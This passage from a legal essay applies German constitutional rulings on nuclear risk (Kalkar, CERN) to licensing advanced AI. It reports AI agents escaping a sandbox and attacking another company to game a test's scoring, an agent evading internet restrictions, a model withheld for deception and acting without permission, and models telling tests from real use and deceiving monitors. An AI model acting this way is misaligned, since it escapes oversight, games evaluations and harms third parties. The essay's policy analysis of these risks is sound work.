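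Courts probably can't supply the missing prohibition. In *In Dubio Pro Futura* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Christoph Bublitz and Christoph Winter propose that when the law leaves several answers equally acceptable, judges should choose the one that best serves humanity's long-term interests, including avoiding disasters from unaligned AI. They present this as a tie-breaker for when all other rules fail to settle the question. It might lead a judge to read the duty to mitigate strictly, but it couldn't create a licensing system. Judges who had to predict which answer helps humanity most would also be making the kind of forecast that the Kalkar ruling left to politicians.

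### The case for a general statute

The Constitutional Court's answer to changing technology was a general statute with an open standard, and AI changes faster than reactors do. The history of the AI Act supports this approach, since ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations and made the draft incomplete. Carey gives an older example of how a precise rule can enforce a mistake. EU rules on fishing nets used to let smaller fish escape, on the theory that this protected stocks. Scientists later questioned the wisdom of removing the larger fish, because this impoverished the genetic stock.

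An open standard can also draw on what companies learn. CSET judged in 2025 that the code's measures went far beyond current industry practice and that almost no one had defined acceptable risk thresholds. The code lets companies choose their own thresholds, but requiring them to set any was an improvement.

This argument supports open terms much better than it supports the present division of labour. In the Kalkar ruling, parliament could leave the acceptable risk open because a licensing authority would settle it and a court could review the decision. An AI law on this pattern would set a strict standard, such as requiring catastrophic harm to be practically impossible, and have a public authority approve each company's thresholds before release. The legislature still wouldn't need to write down engineering details, but it would have chosen the standard and someone other than the developer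 to apply it.

### The case for freedom until someone shows harm

The opposing view starts from the freedom to research and do business. While parliament is silent, the statutory reservation protects that freedom, so an authority can't stop a company merely because nobody has approved AI. The Hesse order on genetic engineering reversed this rule.

American courts apply a related principle to federal agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. The doctrine would hinder an agency that tried to license AI models under an old, general law, while companies could keep developing the models without a law authorising it.

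The practical case against a licensing law is that nobody knows what it should prevent. Carey describes the systemic risks of AI as speculative and diffuse, unlike those of the financial system, which are well documented from experience. A prohibition would also harm people, perhaps patients waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find. In the meantime, ordinary law still applies. A company may have to pay for harm it causes, and people who use a model to make weapons commit a crime.

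This position is weak because it requires harm to be "shown" before AI is restricted. Liability can't repair a disaster that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the company. The Constitutional Court held that the legislature doesn't have to wait until damage is certain. The best version of this position would therefore accept serious warning signs, such as a near miss or a dangerous test result, as enough to justify restrictions. Companies would have to report these signs, so even supporters of freedom have a good reason to want transparency laws like California's.

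### What divides them

Everyone in this dispute can accept that an elected legislature has the last word, but they disagree about what should happen until it legislates. A licensing rule would stop companies from building in the meantime, while a rule that lets them build by default would leave the public bearing the risk. Supporters of a general statute want the legislature to act early but in broad terms, which works only if they can trust whoever fills in the details.

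Whether AI models should need permission before release depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. If a later parliament could withdraw every dangerous model, it would make sense to allow releases first and learn from experience. If a single release could do lasting harm, permission has to come before release. A person could therefore reasonably want a company to need a licence to publish a model's weights, but not to keep a model on its own servers.

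### A technology built abroad

German authorities could stop the SNR-300 because it stood on the lower Rhine, but companies in the United States train many of the most powerful AI models. The EU can set conditions for selling these models in Europe. CSET thinks the conditions may influence models everywhere, because training is so expensive that a company is unlikely to make a separate model for each market. But a company can choose not to sell in Europe, and a ban on sales wouldn't protect Germans from a virus that somebody made elsewhere with a model's help.

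Germany faced this problem with Chernobyl, a reactor over which the Bundestag had no say. A national parliament can decide what happens on its territory and what its citizens may buy, and those decisions are worth making even if they don't remove the danger. But it can't consent on its citizens' behalf to a risk that a foreign company creates, because it has no power to refuse that risk.

The duty to protect may extend slightly further than the statutory reservation. On 15 July 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by men from Yemen about American drone attacks that used the Ramstein air base in Germany. According to the case note *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), the Court held that Germany's general mandate to uphold basic human rights also applies in cases with a foreign element, and that under certain conditions it can become a concrete duty to protect. The complaint still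 failed. A complaint about foreign AI would differ because the people at risk would be in Germany and the company outside its control, whereas the Ramstein case concerned people abroad and a base in Germany. Germany would also have less say over the company than it had in the CERN case, where the government had a vote on the organisation's council.

For models built abroad, the most important German decision may therefore be what the government demands in negotiations with other countries. Parliament has a smaller role here under the Kalkar ruling, because the Basic Law leaves much of foreign policy to the executive. Parliament could still debate the government's aims and would normally have to approve a treaty limiting dangerous AI, but it couldn't make another country sign.

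## Whether catastrophic AI risk can count as residual risk

Even if a legislature had clearly authorised advanced AI, citizens wouldn't have to accept every danger it brought. Under the Kalkar ruling, people must bear uncertainty only if the precautions match the state of science and technology and serious harm appears practically impossible by the standard of practical reason. The permitted probability of harm must also fall as the possible harm grows. The Constitutional Court worked out these conditions for a licensed reactor, whose parts engineers could test one by one.

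### Whether AI safety has a state of science

Officials who license a reactor use the state of science and technology both to identify individual precautions, such as an extra relief valve, and to judge whether all the precautions together make a disaster practically impossible.

AI researchers can already supply some individual precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Under German nuclear law, this would count as a precaution against a suspected danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. Where these agree, an authority could require the same of any other company, but common practice is a weaker standard than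 the one in the Atomic Energy Act.

Judging the precautions as a whole is much harder. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Inspectors of a pressure vessel don't have this problem, because the vessel doesn't behave differently when it is inspected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests before restoring limited use. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, writes in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

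On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower figures indicating better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of four.

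Perplexity measures ability rather than safety, so it could help an authority decide when to demand more protection but not whether the protection is sufficient. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories.

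The reactor engineer Dieter Smidt wanted experimental confirmation before a finding became binding, so he might have treated few AI precautions as compulsory while the science is immature. On the Constitutional Court's reading, immature science can have the opposite effect, because an authority must refuse a licence if a necessary precaution doesn't exist yet. The Court's reading suits AI better, because under Smidt's approach a company would have fewer duties the less anyone understood its product.

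### Safety cases

Other dangerous industries use safety cases to explain why their precautions are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

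Engineers might claim that a reactor's core will stay cool after a pipe breaks. They would divide this into claims about the pumps, the valves and the power supply, and support each with test results. A critic could challenge the evidence for a particular pump. The neighbour at Brunsbüttel won by finding a similar gap in the authority's assessment.

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The proposed measures include penalising models that cheat, keeping tamper-proof records of what they do, and monitoring them with a system that can pause a run automatically, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans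 to make training AI models safer*. The proposals don't cover a model's use inside the company or its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model enters each of those stages.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Network tests can support a claim that a model can't reach the internet during training, but a claim that it would do no harm if it did get out depends on predicting how it would behave in situations nobody has tried. In its November post, OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) to prevent harm.

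The company's own bodies also review these decisions. A safety case would come closer to the Kalkar standard if a public authority examined it and could refuse to let training continue.

### Containment after the incidents of 2026

Developers test AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in isolated environments called sandboxes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that an investigation by two outside organisations found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked and get around it.

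OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, as it explained in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September another agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

Neither incident came close to causing mass death, and the agents in July were trying to do well in a test, not to hurt anyone. But containment failed at a company that was trying to maintain it, and failed again after the company had strengthened it. An authority applying the Kalkar standard could no longer treat an escape as a residual risk and would have to require further precautions. These could include training frontier models without live internet access, which OpenAI now recommends, and having a developer's strongest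 models attack its own barriers to find the gaps, which OpenAI does.

It also uses several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. Suppose a sandbox, a monitoring system and a model's own training each fail once in 100 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But a model that can get out of the sandbox may also be able to deceive the monitor, and if its training has failed, it may try. The chance of all three failing together could then be much closer to one in 100. Nuclear engineers face the same problem when a single flood can disable every backup pump, but they can assess that risk because they know where the pumps are and how high the water can rise.

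### What the experts' estimates measure

Since nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from failure rates, the debate relies largely on surveys. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues to take part in one. About 10 per cent replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses after excluding people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. In the results, which appeared only in September 2026, 51 per cent of respondents across three versions of the question put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

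The general question concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so an answer of 10 per cent isn't a 10 per cent probability that everyone dies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* compares the 2023 survey with the answers of a self-selected Harvard audience to an adapted question. The individual estimates in the table come from Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) and a note by Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

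| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Harvard audience | Same, with AI progress "unimpeded" | None given | Median about 50% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
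| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |

An engineer's failure rate can come from repeated tests, but an estimate of catastrophic AI risk cannot. If a manufacturer tests a relief valve 100,000 times and it sticks 20 times, the rate is 1 in 5,000, and a rival can repeat the test. Nobody can repeat the development of advanced AI and count how often humanity survives. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent is expressing a degree of confidence, and another may give the same figure while imagining a different disaster.

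The wording of a question can also change the answers greatly. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar gap in the 2023 survey. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, considers 10 per cent a reasonable estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade, but says "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

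A court should take these survey numbers into account, but not treat them as measurements. In Kalkar, the court accepted simulations where experience was lacking. Surveys are weaker evidence than simulations, because nobody can check the steps that led to an answer. But they show that many people who know the field regard a catastrophe as a real possibility.

### The proportional rule and eight billion deaths

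The earlier illustration for reactors tolerated an accident with ten deaths at a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the limit falls in proportion to the deaths, the limit for an accident that kills all eight billion people alive is:

(10 ÷ 8,000,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1.25 in 10 trillion a year

This limit equals one extinction every eight trillion years, a period almost 600 times the age of the universe. A 10 per cent risk within a decade is about 1 per cent a year if spread evenly, which is roughly 80 billion times the limit.

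The limit is too strict to be a usable test, although it seems to settle the matter against AI. If something has been tried *n* times without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability of failure is below about 3 divided by *n*. Showing by experience that a technology meets the limit would take 24 trillion years of operation without a disaster. A theoretical proof wouldn't help much, because the chance of an error in the proof would be far greater than 1.25 in 10 trillion.

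The collider at CERN would fail the same test if its defenders had only the record of natural collisions. The Karlsruhe institute equates that record to about a million colliders, so by the statistical rule it shows only that the risk from one collider is below about 3 in a million. Even spread over twenty years, that bound is more than a million times the proportional limit. The Constitutional Court was still right not to stop the collider, because physicists also had evidence from neutron stars and well-tested theory. So for a disaster close to extinction in scale, "practically impossible" has to mean that there is a convincing explanation of why it won't happen, since requiring a proven number wouldn't be sensible.

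Dropping the formula doesn't make AI acceptable, because nobody has an explanation of that kind for advanced AI. The estimates also far exceed any plausible limit. One per cent a year is a thousand times 1 in 100,000, the most lenient figure in Marburger's grey area. He proposed that figure for technical plants, not for the end of humanity, so the risk would still be too high even if the experts had overestimated it by a factor of a thousand. A defender of AI therefore has to show that the estimates are baseless, not just exaggerated.

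### Whether a model can be a prototype

Parliament had time because the Kalkar reactor was a prototype, and the Federal Constitutional Court added that suitable ways to counter the dangers might become available later. AI companies can similarly argue that they learn how a model behaves by using it on a small scale first, and that nobody can write good safety rules for a system that doesn't exist.

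Some developments in 2026 support them. The internal trial that OpenAI interrupted in July worked much as a prototype should, because the failures came to light among a few users and led to new tests. In September the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in TheZvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking users for permission.

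The argument fails once a company releases a model. The SNR-300 stood in one place, and a second reactor would have taken years to build. Copying a model takes very little time, and at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. In the Kalkar case, a political decision was also supposed to come between the prototype and large-scale use, whereas with AI, a company's decision to release a model is often also the decision on large-scale use.

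Even a model that stays inside the company is an imperfect prototype. The July attack happened during a test, before any release, and reached a company that was not involved in the test. Lessons from one model may not apply to the next, because OpenAI expects each level of capability to bring new complexity. The prototype argument therefore works for a small, strictly isolated trial, provided that someone other than the developer decides whether to go further.

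### The case that the risk is not residual

On the strictest reading of Kalkar, residual risk begins only where harm appears practically impossible. Nobody has shown this for systems much more capable than people, and developers say the tools they would need aren't ready. Researchers have also described the danger in advance, so it isn't one of the unknown hazards that citizens must bear because human knowledge is limited. If companies needed a licence, an authority applying the Atomic Energy Act's standard would have to refuse it. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman accept part of this reasoning, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

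This argument is convincing for such future systems but less so for an ordinary chatbot, which can't wipe out humanity even though it uses the same technology. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore needs a threshold for when a system becomes dangerous, and perplexity or training computation can only roughly indicate where that threshold lies.

Supporters of this view should change their minds if developers could monitor advanced models reliably and outsiders confirmed it. This would require tests that a model can't distinguish from real use, and a long record of ever stronger models trying and failing to break out. A theory that explained why training produces the intended behaviour, and correctly predicted that behaviour in new situations, would be even stronger evidence.

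### The case that it is too speculative

The opposing view relies on the CERN decision, in which the judges refused to accept the size of an imagined disaster as a substitute for an argument that it could happen. To kill everyone, an AI system would have to become far more capable than people, pursue a goal that conflicts with their survival, escape control and then defeat every attempt to stop it. Each step is disputed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed even about whether AI could improve itself in a rapidly accelerating cycle. If the state had to act on every survey in which experts gave a worrying probability, it could justify almost any ban.

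As this view holds, surveys can't establish a causal chain. But under the same decision, an intelligible possibility that scientists discuss is enough to require precautions. The collider's critics relied on ideas that contradicted established physics, while warnings about AI come from leading researchers in the field and some of the developers. In the 2026 incidents, agents got out of their developer's control for a time, which also confirms one step in the chain.

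Which part of the risk is speculative also depends on the disaster. For a deadly virus made with a model's help, the pathogen and the people who would use it already exist, so the main uncertainty is how much the model adds to the danger. That is enough to create a duty to take precautions. Extinction caused by an AI system acting on its own depends on more steps that nobody has observed, so a claimant would find that risk much harder to substantiate.

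The sceptics might change their minds if independent laboratories repeatedly found, outside artificial tests, that a capable model keeps resisting its operators' efforts to shut it down. A controlled study could also persuade them if it showed that novices with a model's help can complete difficult laboratory steps on a harmless substitute for a pathogen. The sceptics' case would be stronger if capabilities stopped improving for years, or if more capable models became steadily easier to control.

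### The case for knowingly accepting it

Someone can take the danger seriously and still think that a legislature may accept it. AI already helps in healthcare, research and education, and a ban would also cause some deaths. The Kalkar ruling left this kind of choice to parliament. OpenAI similarly writes, in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that any move towards AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend on "informed democratic choices".

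Whether the bargain is reasonable depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die in the world each year. If AI prevented 1 per cent of these deaths, it would save 600,000 lives a year. An extinction risk of 1 in a million a year means an average loss of 8,000 lives a year, so a legislature could argue that the benefit is much greater. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the average loss is 80 million lives, which no medical benefit could outweigh because it is more than the number who die now from all causes. These averages also leave out the people who would never be born, so they understate the harm of extinction.

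German constitutional law probably wouldn't allow the larger bargain. The CERN decision required apocalyptic events to be practically impossible, with no exception for useful technologies. In 2016 the judges gave parliament wide freedom to refuse a risk it had once accepted, but that doesn't mean parliament is equally free to accept any risk. It has more freedom to accept the risk of smaller disasters, as it has with road traffic.

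A legislature also can't knowingly accept a risk if it has no idea how large the risk is. Members could vote on the basis of a broad range of probabilities, but they would have to say which end they believed and why. Researchers' views on policy are relevant, though not decisive. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

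Maas's argument about safer ways to make the same product applies here too, so supporters of the bargain should be most interested in evidence about alternatives. If models too limited to escape human control could find most of the new medicines, more powerful ones would add risk for little extra benefit. The case for accepting that risk would be much stronger if only the most powerful models could find these medicines and the danger proved to be close to one in a million.
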